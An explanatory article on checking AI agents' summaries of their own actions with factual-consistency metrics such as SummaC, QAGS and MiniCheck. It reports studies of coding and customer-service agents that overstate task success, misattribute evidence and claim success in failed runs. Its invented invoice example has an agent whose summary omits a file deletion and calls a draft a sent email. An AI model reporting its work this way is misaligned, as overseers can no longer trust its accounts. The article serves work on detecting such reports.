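# Checking summaries of computer actions with factual-consistency metrics from text summarization

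## Action logs, their summaries and what counts as a faithful summary

An action log is the recorded sequence of actions taken on a computer. Each log entry records one action, usually with a time, an actor, an object and a result. For example, an entry might show that the user renamed a file at 14:02 and that the rename succeeded. Current research focuses mostly on logs from software agents, programs in which a language model chooses the next step and carries it out through tools that edit files, run commands or operate a browser. Most users of these agents read only an action summary, a short account of the log written by a language model, often as the agent's closing report on its own work.

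Researchers in news summarization have long studied whether a summary matches its source. They call a summary faithful, or factually consistent, when the source supports its content, and they have built automatic metrics to measure this. Entailment checks such as SummaC score a summary by how strongly a model of logical inference predicts that the source implies it. Question-answering checks such as QAGS answer the same questions from the source and the summary, then compare the answers. Researchers developed both kinds of check on news articles. An action log is a list of terse entries, and its readers want to know who took an action, whether it worked and what it was for, which is somewhat different from what they want from a news story.

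### What a log holds, and why people read the summary

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collects almost 18,000 sessions in which developers worked with coding agents on public software projects. The logs contain the users' prompts, the agents' replies, and more than 2 million tool calls with their results. Over 45% of the calls are shell commands, so an entry is often a line of command syntax. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) uses a smaller release of the same collection. It found a median of 59 actions per session and a median of four claims, meaning single checkable statements, in the agent's final report. The average report referred to about one action in eleven.

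The same paper points out that a log can serve as evidence because the software around the model records each tool call as it happens, while the model writes only the summary. But logs mostly omit the reasons and permissions behind actions. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) notes that a tool history may show that a message was sent without showing which request authorized the recipient, and a record of every edit may not show why a shared file was in scope.

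Reading a log from top to bottom is also hard work, so people skip it. *Atlas* (2026) notes that comparing two findings can mean jumping between distant entries and remembering the details, and *AgentTrails* (2026) adds that a chronological list hides which step depended on which. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that they rarely looked at action logs while an agent ran, and spot-checked afterwards. One said of the agent's final list of changes, "I can easily eyeball it". Another said, "The only thing that matters is the end: what did you do?" Twelve of the 17 worked at the researchers' own company and most gave their agents small tasks, so the habit may differ on long jobs, though it is hard to see why it would be weaker there.

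In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) observed people using an agent that operates a web browser. They found that a trace detailed enough to expose errors was too long to read, while a summary of the overall process could hide the errors. *HANSEL* (2026) points out that a user who wants to verify the summary has to go back to the execution, so the summary no longer saves them that reading. An automatic check would do the reading for them.

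### A small log and a faulty summary

Suppose an agent has been working in a folder of invoices while its user was at the same computer. The log has eight entries:

1. The agent opens the folder Invoices.
2. The agent opens march.xlsx.
3. The agent changes cell D14 from 410 to 140.
4. The agent saves march.xlsx.
5. The user renames april.xlsx to april_old.xlsx.
6. The agent deletes april_old.xlsx.
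7. The agent drafts an email to Dana with march.xlsx attached.
8. The agent saves the draft.

A model then writes this summary:

> The agent changed a cell in the March sheet to correct a typing error. It renamed the April file. It emailed the March sheet to Dana.

The summary reads well and every noun in it comes from somewhere in the log, apart from the typing error. Split into claims and set against the entries, it looks like this:

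| Claim | Relevant entries | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The agent changed a cell in the March sheet | 2, 3, 4 | Supported |
| The change was meant to correct a typing error | 3 | Unsupported purpose claim |
| The agent renamed the April file | 5 | Wrong attribution: the user did it |
| The agent emailed the March sheet to Dana | 7, 8 | Unsupported result claim: the log ends with a draft |
| (none) | 6 | Omission: the agent deleted a file |

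A purpose claim is a claim about why somebody took an action. Changing 410 to 140 swaps two digits, so it is reasonable to guess that the agent was fixing a typing error. But the log would look the same if the agent had copied a corrected figure from another document or falsified an invoice.

The rename happened, but the summary credits it to the wrong actor. This is a wrong attribution, which assigns a real action or result to the wrong actor, object, source or version. The summary also contains a false result claim, which is a claim about what an action achieved. It describes a saved draft as a delivered email, so Dana may be waiting for a file that nobody has sent.

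The omission is probably the worst of the four faults, because the summary leaves out entry 6, the only step that destroys anything. The summary also wrongly says that the agent renamed the April file, so a user will assume that the file still exists under another name. A metric that checks each sentence of the summary for support will miss the omission, because no sentence covers entry 6. Someone could correct all three faulty claims and still leave the user unaware of the deletion.

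### Faithful and true

A statement in a summary is faithful if the source supports it, whether or not it is true. The usual form of this distinction comes from *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020), which calls any part of a summary that the source does not support a hallucination. The paper describes two kinds, either of which may turn out to be true. An intrinsic hallucination misuses material from the source, as the rename claim does, and an extrinsic hallucination adds material from outside it, as the typing error does.

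A summary can be faithful to its log without being true, and the reverse is also possible. In one of Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' sessions, a participant asked the browser agent to put a pizza in a shopping cart. The agent's log recorded three added items, and the participant read this and believed it, but the cart in the browser held two. A summary saying "three items added" would have been faithful to that log but false. If 410 really was a typing error, the invoice summary's claim about purpose is true but still unfaithful.

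How much this matters depends on how often unsupported content is also wrong. Maynez and colleagues had annotators read 500 BBC articles, each with four machine-written one-sentence summaries and one by a journalist. More than 70% of the summaries contained a hallucination, and over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations were erroneous. *SUMMAC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) relies on this result when it counts every unsupported addition as an inconsistency, even if the addition is accurate. Treating unsupported content as false worked well enough for the summarizers of that period, but it may work less well for action summaries, in which a model's guess at a purpose will often be right.

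Maynez and colleagues were willing to accept content unsupported by the source if background knowledge confirmed it, for example when a summary correctly adds the year of an election. This is harder to defend for a log summary, because the reader wants to know what happened on a particular machine at a particular time, and general knowledge can't establish whether an email was sent.

A claim can fail to be faithful in two ways, and the difference decides what the user should do next. The log may contradict the claim, or it may just not support it. Research on natural language inference (NLI), the task of predicting whether one text follows from another, has labels for this. The source is the premise and the claim is the hypothesis. The premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or is neutral towards it. Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, write the definitions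 out and add a category. Let $D$ be the source, $s$ the claim, $E$ general knowledge of the world, and let $\vDash$ mean "logically implies":

- Supported: $D \vDash s$.
- Contradicting: $D \vDash \neg s$.
- Out-dependent: $D \nvDash s$, but $D$ and $E$ together imply $s$.
- Fabricated: $D$ implies neither $s$ nor $\neg s$, and adding $E$ does not yield $s$ either.

The out-dependent category includes claims such as "Jack Nicklaus won the Masters" when the article mentions only that Nicklaus wore a green jacket. A golf fan would call that claim supported, but someone who doesn't know that the winner receives a green jacket would not. About 9% of the annotated machine-written sentences fell into this category, which limits how well two people, or a person and a metric, can agree. The same problem arises with logs. Suppose a log shows that a file did not exist and that an installer, which normally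 creates that file, then ran successfully. Readers could disagree about whether the log supports the claim that the installer created the file.

Whether a claim contradicts a log can depend on whether the log is complete. "It emailed the March sheet to Dana" is fabricated but not contradicting under the definitions above, because nothing in the eight entries rules out a sent email. But a user who knows that the log lists every action the agent took can conclude that the claim is false, because no entry records sending an email. Similarly, entry 5 conflicts with the rename claim only if there was a single rename, which a complete log would establish. Readers don't treat a news article as a complete list of what happened, so there is no reason to expect a metric built for news articles to draw this inference.

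### How common the errors are

The closest evidence comes from *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026), which studies the reports that coding agents write about their own work. It took reports known to be faulty from *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which examined 20,574 real sessions for episodes in which a developer pushed back against an agent. Inaccurate self-reporting occurred in 22.58% of the 16,118 episodes found, and its share grew over time even as episodes overall became rarer.

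Yang and colleagues started from 1,221 annotations in that category and kept a case only if the user had challenged a claim about the work and the agent's reply then conceded or corrected it. This left 395 claims. For 56 of them the records could not establish the relevant state of the work. The researchers compared each of the other 339 with the log and sorted the discrepancies into four categories:

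| Category | Claims (share of 339) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misreported observations | 45 (13.3%) | The report put the number of pending to-do items at 14; the directory held 10 |
| Misattributed evidence | 28 (8.3%) | The report called a new deployment healthy; the health result belonged to an older version |
| Overstated task success | 235 (69.3%) | The report announced a database repair; the new routine discarded every command it was meant to run |
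| Faulty technical explanations | 42 (12.4%) | The report blamed one audio component for a silence; no test had isolated it |

The shares add up to more than 100% because a claim can belong to several categories. Overstated success is the most common category, and the email to Dana would fall under it because the summary presents the draft, a real intermediate step, as the finished job. Similarly, many of the reports in the study described real edits and passing tests and were wrong only in what they concluded from them.

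The other faults in the invoice example fit Yang and colleagues' categories less neatly. Their misattribution category covers the wrong source, the wrong object and the wrong version of a piece of work, but it has no subtype for an agent that takes credit for something the user did. The faulty explanations they describe concern how software behaves, not why anybody acted. They leave out omissions by design, because they analyze only claims that somebody made.

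All 339 claims come from reports that users challenged, so these shares don't show how common each error is across all reports. Users challenge the errors they notice, and a failed repair becomes obvious the next time the program runs, while a miscounted to-do list can go unread for weeks. This difference may well have inflated the 69.3% share for overstated success.

To estimate how common unfaithful claims were, the researchers drew a separate random sample of 500 sessions and took one complete report from each of the 467 sessions that had one. They excluded 16 reports as out of scope and 16 more whose scope they could not settle. One author annotated the claims in the remaining 435 reports against the preceding log, and another verified the annotations. They counted a claim as unfaithful only if they found counterevidence or an identifiable assertion that went beyond the records. A missing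 test was not enough on its own. By that standard, 162 of the 435 reports (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim. Of those 162, 62 had exactly one, 43 had two and 57 had three or more.

That figure is high, but Yang and colleagues offer it only as a description of their sample. They treat claims they could not resolve or did not extract as if they were correct, which lowers the figure. All the sessions come from SWE-chat, whose contributors are an unusual group of early adopters who opted into public logging. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's figures are based on the same collection, as are some of Tang and colleagues', so these studies do not independently confirm each other.

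Evidence from outside programming is more limited but supports the same conclusion. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) examined 9,876 simulated customer-service runs for an airline, a retailer and a telecom company. In 616 of the 1,730 failed runs (36% of failures and about 6% of all runs), the agent claimed success in its last message, for instance by saying that a refund had gone through. Advani checked the messages against the final state of the database, so the study measures whether they were true, and only indirectly whether a log supported them.

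### Measuring agreement with human judgment

Researchers test an automatic check by comparing its output with human verdicts on the same summaries or claims. They usually report balanced accuracy, a correlation or kappa.

Balanced accuracy exists because plain accuracy is easy to inflate. Take 100 claims, of which 90 are supported and 10 are not. A useless check that passes everything is right 90% of the time. Balanced accuracy takes the accuracy on the supported claims and the accuracy on the unsupported claims separately and averages them:

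$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{TP}{TP+FN} + \frac{TN}{TN+FP}\right)$$

Here $TP$ is the number of supported claims that the check passes and $FN$ the number it wrongly rejects; $TN$ is the number of unsupported claims that it rejects and $FP$ the number it wrongly passes. The useless check scores 100% on one group and 0% on the other, for an average of 50%. Random guessing also averages 50%, whatever the mix of claims. A check that passes 81 of the 90 supported claims and rejects 6 of the 10 unsupported ones scores 90% and 60%, for an average of 75%. Its plain accuracy is 87%, lower than the useless check's 90%. Laban and colleagues chose this measure because the share of consistent summaries in their six test sets ranges from under 7% to over 90%.

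Balanced accuracy is calculated from yes-or-no verdicts, so if a metric produces a score instead, as many do, somebody has to choose a cut-off. Correlation requires no cut-off. It measures how closely the scores rise and fall with human ratings, on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relation. Suppose people rate four summaries 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a metric scores them 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4. The scores follow the overall trend but swap the top two summaries, and the correlation is 0.8. Halving all the metric's scores would leave the correlation unchanged, so a high correlation doesn't show which score should trigger a warning to the user.

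Kappa measures the agreement between two raters beyond what chance would produce. With $p_o$ for the observed agreement and $p_e$ for the agreement expected by chance,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

so that 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich give a case small enough to work by hand. They used a model judge, a general language model prompted to decide whether a claim is supported, and had a person code 99 of the same claims without seeing its verdicts:

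| | Judge: supported | Judge: unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| Human: supported | 29 | 7 |
| Human: unsupported | 37 | 26 |

The person and the judge agree on 29 + 26 = 55 claims, so $p_o$ is 0.556. The person accepted 36 of the 99 claims and the judge 66. If their verdicts were independent, both would accept a claim with probability 0.364 × 0.667 = 0.242 and both would reject it with probability 0.636 × 0.333 = 0.212, which makes $p_e$ 0.455. Kappa is then 0.101 / 0.545, or 0.185, and the authors declined to draw conclusions from the judge's verdicts. With the human coding as the reference, the balanced accuracy from the same table is the mean of 29/36 and 26/63, about 61%. The table also shows that the judge accepted 37 claims that the person rejected and rejected only 7 that the person accepted, a difference in direction that neither kappa nor balanced accuracy measures.

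For comparison, the two authors who coded Yang and colleagues' 339 claims reached an average kappa of 0.757 across the study's eleven subtypes. Advani reports 91.5% agreement between hand labels and automatic ones, with a kappa of 0.86. (On a sample split evenly between two labels, as Advani's was, 91.5% works out to 0.83.)

When one verdict is rare, kappa can be low even though raters agree on most claims. Suppose two raters each flag 5 of 100 claims as unsupported, with no claim flagged by both. They agree on 90 claims, but the agreement expected by chance is 90.5, so kappa is −0.05. Tang and colleagues cite this sensitivity to rare verdicts as their reason for reporting plain percent agreement. For checking action summaries, the low kappa seems less misleading than the 90% agreement, because the flagged claims are the ones a user would act on, and the raters agreed on none of them.

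## How entailment checks score a summary

An entailment check uses an NLI model to judge whether the source supports the summary. The model takes a premise and a hypothesis and returns probabilities for entailment, contradiction and neutral, which add up to 1. For the premise "The agent saves the draft" and the hypothesis "The agent saved something", a good model assigns almost all the probability to entailment. For the hypothesis "The agent left the draft unsaved", it should assign most of the probability to contradiction.

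NLI models learn from large collections of sentence pairs that crowd workers wrote and labeled. The premises in one collection, SNLI, are image captions, while another, MNLI, covers a wider range of writing. Models came close to human accuracy on these collections, so researchers applied them to summaries unchanged, with poor results. As Laban and colleagues recount, one group found that ranking candidate summaries by NLI score could increase the number of factual errors. Another found that an off-the-shelf model judged summaries correctly 52% of the time, barely better than guessing.

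Laban and colleagues blamed the length of the premise. The models had learned from single sentences, and in pilot tests they failed on documents of 50 sentences or more. They could also fail on short texts. One example in the SummaC paper pairs a four-sentence document with a three-sentence summary whose last sentence the document doesn't support. With the whole document as the premise and the whole summary as the hypothesis, a competitive NLI model put the probability of entailment at 0.91.

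### SummaC step by step

The simpler variant of SummaC is "zero-shot", meaning that it needs no training beyond what the NLI model has already had. It works in four steps:

1. Split the source into $M$ blocks and the summary into $N$ blocks. By default each block is one sentence.
2. Run the NLI model on every pair, with source block $i$ as the premise and summary block $j$ as the hypothesis. Write the entailment probability $E_{ij}$ into a matrix with $M$ rows and $N$ columns.
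3. Take the maximum of each column, which is the strongest support that any one source block gives to that summary block.
4. Average the maxima.

As a formula:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\max_{i} E_{ij}$$

For the document that scored 0.91 as a whole, the matrix looks like this:

| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
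| Source sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Source sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Source sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| **Column maximum** | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.04 |

The average of 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04 is 0.67. Without the third sentence the summary would score 0.985.

The column maxima are more useful to a reader than the average because they show which sentence lacks support. A single unsupported sentence also lowers the average less as the summary gets longer. If nine sentences score 0.98 and a tenth scores 0.04, the summary still scores 0.89.

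Taking the maximum has a weakness too, since one falsely high score is enough to pass an unsupported sentence. Suppose an NLI model gives a falsely high score to one unrelated pair in a hundred. An unsupported sentence checked against a 33-sentence article, about the average length in one of SummaC's test sets, then has a 28% chance of getting at least one such score ($1 - 0.99^{33}$, if the mistakes are independent). The chance rises with the length of the source.

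### Learning from the whole column

The trained variant, SummaC-Conv, uses every score in a column to reduce this dependence on extreme values. It counts how many scores fall into each of a set of equal-width bins. With five bins (0 to 0.2, 0.2 to 0.4 and so on), the first column above becomes the histogram 2, 0, 1, 0, 1. The second becomes 3, 0, 0, 0, 1 and the third 4, 0, 0, 0, 0.

A convolution layer then turns each histogram into a single number. The layer's window is as long as the histogram, so the operation amounts to a weighted sum:

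$$s_j = \sum_{h=1}^{H} w_h\, b_{hj}$$

Here $b_{hj}$ is the number of scores from column $j$ that fall into bin $h$, and $w_h$ is the learned weight of that bin. The same weights apply to every summary sentence, and the final score is the average of the $s_j$. In the first column, the zero-shot variant ignores the 0.43 because 0.98 is higher. The trained variant can count the 0.43 as additional support, or give it no weight if middling scores were uninformative in the training data.

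Laban and colleagues used 50 bins, each 0.02 wide, because accuracy stopped improving beyond that number. The layer therefore has only about 50 weights to learn, and 10,000 examples were enough to train it. Half of those examples were consistent news summaries. A program had inserted errors into the other half, for instance by negating a sentence.

The more accurate score is less transparent, because a low score is no longer traceable to a particular source sentence. Source text unrelated to a claim can also change the claim's score, because the histogram holds counts and the extra text adds to its lowest bins.

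### Results on news summaries

Laban and colleagues tested both variants on six collections of human-annotated summaries of news articles from CNN, the Daily Mail or the BBC. They chose each check's cut-off individually for each collection, using separate validation data. They measured speed on 503 articles with a single graphics card.

| Check | Balanced accuracy | Documents per minute |
|---|---|---|
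| SummaC, trained | 74.4% | 433 |
| SummaC, zero-shot | 72.1% | 435 |
| QuestEval, a question-answering check | 69.4% | 23 |
| NLI on the whole document | 61.3% | 6,200 |
| Matching of names | 56.8% | 55,900 |

SummaC is much slower than whole-document NLI because it runs the model on every pairing of an article sentence with a summary sentence, which takes about 100 runs for a 33-sentence article and a three-sentence summary. It is still about 19 times faster than QuestEval, which has to generate and answer questions.

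These results are now mainly of historical interest because the summaries came from outdated systems. The averages also hide large differences between collections. The zero-shot variant scored 83.8% on one collection but 58.4% on the BBC summaries that Maynez and colleagues annotated, where the best check scored only 66.4%.

The choice of probability made little difference. The trained variant scored 74.4% with the entailment probability alone, 72.5% with the contradiction probability alone and 74.0% with all three. These are yes-or-no tests of consistency, so the scores do not measure how well a check distinguishes a claim that contradicts the source from one that is absent from it.

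### How large the blocks should be

To find out whether sentences were the right unit, Laban and colleagues varied the size of the blocks on both sides. They repeated this with two NLI models, one trained on MNLI alone and a stronger one trained on MNLI and VitaminC, a collection based on small factual edits to Wikipedia. The zero-shot variant produced these balanced accuracies:

| Source block | MNLI, whole summary | MNLI, summary sentences | MNLI + VitaminC, whole summary | MNLI + VitaminC, summary sentences |
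|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole article | 56.4% | 57.4% | 72.1% | 73.1% |
| Paragraph | 59.8% | 65.2% | 69.8% | 72.6% |
| Two sentences | 64.0% | 71.2% | 69.7% | 72.5% |
| One sentence | 58.7% | 70.3% | 68.4% | 72.1% |

Performance fell when the source blocks were finer than the summary blocks. When the source was split into single sentences, leaving the summary whole instead of splitting it too lowered performance by 11.6 points for the MNLI model and 3.7 for the stronger one. This is because a summary of several sentences rarely follows from any single sentence in the article. The same problem can occur when one summary sentence combines facts from different places, or when a claim depends on several log entries.

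Laban and colleagues recommend splitting both texts into sentences. Doing so raised the MNLI model's accuracy from 56.4% to 70.3%. The stronger model scored 72.1% with or without splitting, and the best zero-shot result came from checking each summary sentence against the entire article. So much of the gap between whole-document NLI and SummaC in the earlier table is probably due to better training data for the NLI model, and less of it to splitting than Laban and colleagues suggest. The trained variant did only slightly better with two-sentence source blocks (74.7%) than with single sentences (74.4%).

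### Longer premises and better training data

Later checkers still compared a premise with a hypothesis, but used premises longer than one sentence. AlignScore, which Zha and colleagues released in 2023, uses almost the same arithmetic as SummaC's zero-shot version. It splits the source into passages of about 350 words, scores each summary sentence against every passage, and averages each sentence's highest score. Its main novelty is its training data. Wang, Kulkarni and Qi (2024), in *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency*, explain that the 4.7 million training examples came from seven kinds of task, including question answering and paraphrase detection, all converted into pairs of a context and a claim.

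Even with more data, AlignScore was unreliable on details. Wang and colleagues changed "Archduchess Marie Louise" to "Archduchess Mari Louze" in a claim, and the score stayed at 0.97. When they changed "2,000 ft" to "2000 ft", which means the same thing, the score dropped from 0.98 to 0.02. They then cleaned the data, cut it to roughly a tenth, and added examples with altered names and numbers. The resulting model gave "2000 ft" a score of 0.86 and outperformed AlignScore on average in all four groups of tests. A checker for action summaries would need to be at least this careful with small differences, such as 410 and 140, which contain the same digits.

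*MiniCheck* (Tang, Laban and Durrett, 2024) addresses claims whose support lies in more than one sentence. Its authors could not find enough realistic training examples, so they had GPT-4 write them. The first method starts from a claim that a person wrote and works backwards:

1. A language model breaks the claim into its separate facts, for example that the Tijuana Stadium has a capacity of 3,000.
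2. GPT-4 writes two sentences for each fact that support it only in combination. One gives the stadium's earlier capacity as 1,500, and the other describes renovations that doubled it.
3. GPT-4 writes a passage that includes all of these sentences. The passage supports the claim.
4. GPT-4 writes another passage with one sentence missing. If the remaining text no longer supports the fact, the passage becomes an unsupported example.

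The second method starts from real news articles. GPT-4 summarizes part of an article in one sentence. The researchers then delete the article's sentences one at a time, asking GPT-4 after each deletion which facts the remaining text still supports. The two methods produced only 14,000 examples, so the researchers added 21,000 difficult pairs from an existing NLI collection. Without the 14,000 examples, the best MiniCheck model's balanced accuracy fell from 74.7% to 59.9%.

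Those accuracies come from LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark the same paper assembled from ten human-annotated datasets. It covers summaries of news, interviews and meetings, as well as answers from search engines and chatbots. Unlike in the SummaC tests, every checker used one fixed cut-off. AlignScore reached 70.4%, zero-shot SummaC 67.9% and trained SummaC only 62.1%, while GPT-4 reached 75.3%. Tuning the cut-off for each dataset raised trained SummaC to 71.3%. Much of its apparent advantage on the older benchmark therefore depended on labeled data for tuning, which a user checking action summaries will usually lack. The best MiniCheck model gained only 0.4 points from tuning, and checking the 13,000 test claims cost $0.24 with it, compared with $107 with GPT-4.

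*MiniCheck* also tested whether a checker should split each summary sentence into its separate facts, typically two to four. Splitting raised AlignScore's average by 1.1 points and zero-shot SummaC's by 1.2, but it lowered the best MiniCheck model's by 1.4 and barely changed GPT-4's. The paper advises against splitting because it takes two to four times as much computation without a consistent gain. That seems right if only the average matters. Splitting would still help a user by showing that the log supports "the agent changed a cell" but not "to correct a typing error". A single verdict on the sentence would show only that something is wrong.

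MiniCheck's training merges "contradiction" and "neutral", which earlier NLI models kept separate, into a single label, "unsupported". Its output therefore doesn't show whether the log contradicts a claim or merely fails to confirm it.

Lei, Li and colleagues (2025), in *FactCG*, found that MiniCheck's training claims were still too easy. They counted how many linked facts a checker must connect to verify each claim. One fact was enough for 71% of the claims made from news articles, but for only 43% of the supported claims in real summaries written by language models. To make harder examples, they extracted a network of entities and relations from a document, picked a chain of three or four links, and had a language model write a claim covering the whole chain. Deleting one link from the document made the claim unsupported. No language model had to judge whether a claim was supported, which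 removes one source of labeling errors. Trained on these examples and MiniCheck's, the FactCG checker outperformed GPT-4o on LLM-AggreFact, though with a cut-off tuned for each dataset.

A larger successor, Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, learned from examples that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had written. LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* credits its success to careful selection of this data, since it beat much larger models when it came out. Ollama, which distributes the model, advises users to split a summary into sentences but to leave the source whole unless it exceeds 32,000 tokens (words or parts of words). The changes from SummaC onwards are easiest to compare side by side:

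| Checker | Premise | Training data | Hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummaC, zero-shot | One sentence | NLI sentence pairs | One summary sentence |
| AlignScore | About 350 words | 4.7 million examples from seven tasks | One summary sentence |
| MiniCheck, best model | About 500 words | 21,000 NLI pairs and 14,000 synthetic examples | One claim, usually a sentence |
| FactCG | 400 to 550 tokens | MiniCheck's data and longer chains of facts | One claim, usually a sentence |
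| Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B | Up to 32,000 tokens | Synthetic examples from a larger model | One summary sentence |

The hypothesis can also be shorter than a sentence. In *PrefixNLI*, Harary, Hirsch and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to judge unfinished text, so that it can steer a summarizer away from unsupported words during writing. An unfinished sentence counts as entailed if some sensible ending would make the whole sentence entailed. On fragments of annotated summaries, the model's F1 score for detecting unsupported text was 47.6, compared with 33.3 for MiniCheck. (F1 combines the share of errors that a checker catches with the share of its alarms that are correct; 100 is perfect.) Both scores are low, partly because a fragment gives a checker little information.

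Even with a longer premise, a checker can still miss evidence in some parts of it. In *Verify with Caution*, Godbole and Jia (2025) tested five leading metrics and found them biased against summaries that paraphrased heavily or drew on distant parts of the source. Source length still matters for newer models. In *GauntletScore*, Hobbs and Hinson (2026) tested one commercial checker on whole documents. It scored 80.2% on sources under 200 words and 74.7% on those of 800 words or more, though the mix of datasets differs between the two groups.

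### The leading checkers in late 2026

The highest-ranked single models on LLM-AggreFact are now "decision models", which several companies released in 2026. A decision model takes a question with a fixed set of answers and returns one of them with a probability, without writing any text. When the question is whether a document supports a claim, the model does essentially the same job as an NLI model.

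Hobbs and Hinson report the leaderboard as of mid-November 2026. Bespoke Labs' nimble-v4-max leads the published models with a balanced accuracy of 79.5%, and Cloudflare's Clef follows with 79.0%. The top five are within one point of each other, too close to rank with confidence. GauntletScore, a product of Hobbs and Hinson's own company, also reaches 79.5% by combining the answers of two decision models and a general language model.

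The benchmark has gained an eleventh dataset since 2024, so these averages are not directly comparable with MiniCheck's. On the original ten datasets, nimble-v4-max averages 78.4%, which is 3.7 points above the best MiniCheck model's 74.7%. That is modest progress for more than two years in which language models improved greatly at most other tasks. Some of the remaining errors may reflect disputable human labels, in which case no checker could get much closer to 100%.

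Splitting the summary still helps in at least one setting. In the dataset of CNN and Daily Mail summaries, each "claim" is a summary several sentences long. The six published models with the highest overall averages scored between 63.9% and 67.8% there, below the older MiniCheck (69.9%) and FactCG (70.1%). GauntletScore reached 76.5%. Hobbs and Hinson examined 15 of these claims that their system got right and one of its decision models got wrong. In eight of them, the difference came from reading the summary one sentence at a time. The exact margin is uncertain because the dataset has only 57 unsupported claims, but the result fits SummaC's example of two good sentences hiding a bad one.

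Similar averages can also hide different mistakes. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (Do Rosario and Atef, 2026) compared the decision model Jev with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 495 claims from the benchmark. Their balanced accuracies were almost equal, at 73.3% and 73.8%, and Jev cost 187 times less. But Jev passed 23% of the unsupported claims and GPT-6 Astra passed 14%, a large difference for anyone relying on the checker to catch false reports. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) found that Jev stayed within three points of GPT-6 when a judge could read the verdict directly from the text, but fell behind when the judge had to work it out, as in mathematics, code and logic. A checker would probably have to work out whether an agent edited 14 files, because it has to count the entries.

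### A matrix for the invoice log

The same arithmetic applies to two sentences from the invoice summary. The scores below are invented to show the calculation. "The agent" replaces "it" in the second sentence because each sentence goes into the NLI model separately.

| Log entry | "The agent changed a cell in the March sheet to correct a typing error." | "The agent emailed the March sheet to Dana." |
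|---|---|---|
| 1. The agent opens the folder Invoices. | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2. The agent opens march.xlsx. | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| 3. The agent changes cell D14 from 410 to 140. | 0.38 | 0.00 |
| 4. The agent saves march.xlsx. | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| 5. The user renames april.xlsx to april_old.xlsx. | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| 6. The agent deletes april_old.xlsx. | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 7. The agent drafts an email to Dana with march.xlsx attached. | 0.01 | 0.74 |
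| 8. The agent saves the draft. | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| **Column maximum** | 0.38 | 0.74 |

The average of the two maxima is 0.56, so this pair of sentences would pass with a cut-off of 0.5, even though each contains an unsupported claim. If the check were applied to each sentence separately, it would flag the first but still pass the second, because entry 7 differs from the second sentence's claim only in that the agent drafted the email and did not send it.

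The first sentence gets a middling score partly because entry 3 does not include the sheet's name, which appears only in entries 2, 4 and 7. MiniCheck would not have this problem because the whole log, at 48 words, would fit into a single premise and the matrix would have one row. Entry 6, the deletion that the summary omits, supplies no column maximum in the matrix above, so removing it from the log would leave the score at 0.56.

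## How question-answering checks score a summary

If a summary says that Dana renamed a file, a question-answering check might include the question "Who renamed the file?" The summary's answer is "Dana", so a different answer from the source suggests an error. The check can include several questions about one sentence and show which detail caused the mismatch, whereas SummaC gives the sentence a single score.

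### QAGS step by step

QAGS (Question Answering and Generation for Summarization) comes from Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020), in *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*. It uses one model to write questions and another to answer them:

1. A language-processing tool finds the named entities and noun phrases in the summary. Ten of them become the selected answers.
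2. For each selected answer, the first model writes ten questions that the answer should fit, which makes 100. This model learned from NewsQA, a collection of questions that crowd workers wrote about CNN articles.
3. A filter removes duplicates, questions of fewer than three words, and questions to which the second model finds no answer.
4. The 20 most probable questions remain. If fewer than 20 pass the filter, the program repeats some at random.
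5. The second model answers each question twice, once from the summary and once from the source. It can only copy out a stretch of text or report that there is no answer.
6. The program measures how many words each pair of answers shares and averages the results.

Wang and colleagues first define the ideal version of this score. Let $X$ be the source, $Y$ the summary, $Q$ a question and $A$ an answer, and let $D$ measure how similar two sets of answer probabilities are:

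$$\mathbb{E}_{Q \sim p(Q \mid Y)}\big[D\big(p(A \mid Q, X),\; p(A \mid Q, Y)\big)\big]$$

In words, this is the average similarity of the answers over every question that somebody could ask about the summary, with likelier questions counting for more. Nobody can list all those questions, so QAGS uses the $K = 20$ most probable ones and the best answer to each. With $a_k^X$ for the answer to question $k$ from the source and $a_k^Y$ for the answer from the summary,

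$$\text{QAGS} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \text{F1}\big(a_k^X, a_k^Y\big)$$

F1 here measures the word overlap between two answers. It combines the share of each answer's words that also occur in the other, and runs from 0 (no words in common) to 1 (the same words). The usual scoring rules ignore capitalization, punctuation, and the words "a", "an" and "the".

One of the paper's examples pairs an article about a knife attack in London with a faulty summary. To the question "What did the attacker have?", the article gives "a large knife" and the summary gives "a knife and a fire extinguisher". Without the articles, these are two words and four words, with "knife" in common. The shares are 1/2 and 1/4, so

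$$\text{F1} = \frac{2 \times 0.5 \times 0.25}{0.5 + 0.25} = 0.33$$

The same calculation for the other questions gives:

| Question | Answer from the article | Answer from the summary | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did the attacker have? | a large knife | a knife and a fire extinguisher | 0.33 |
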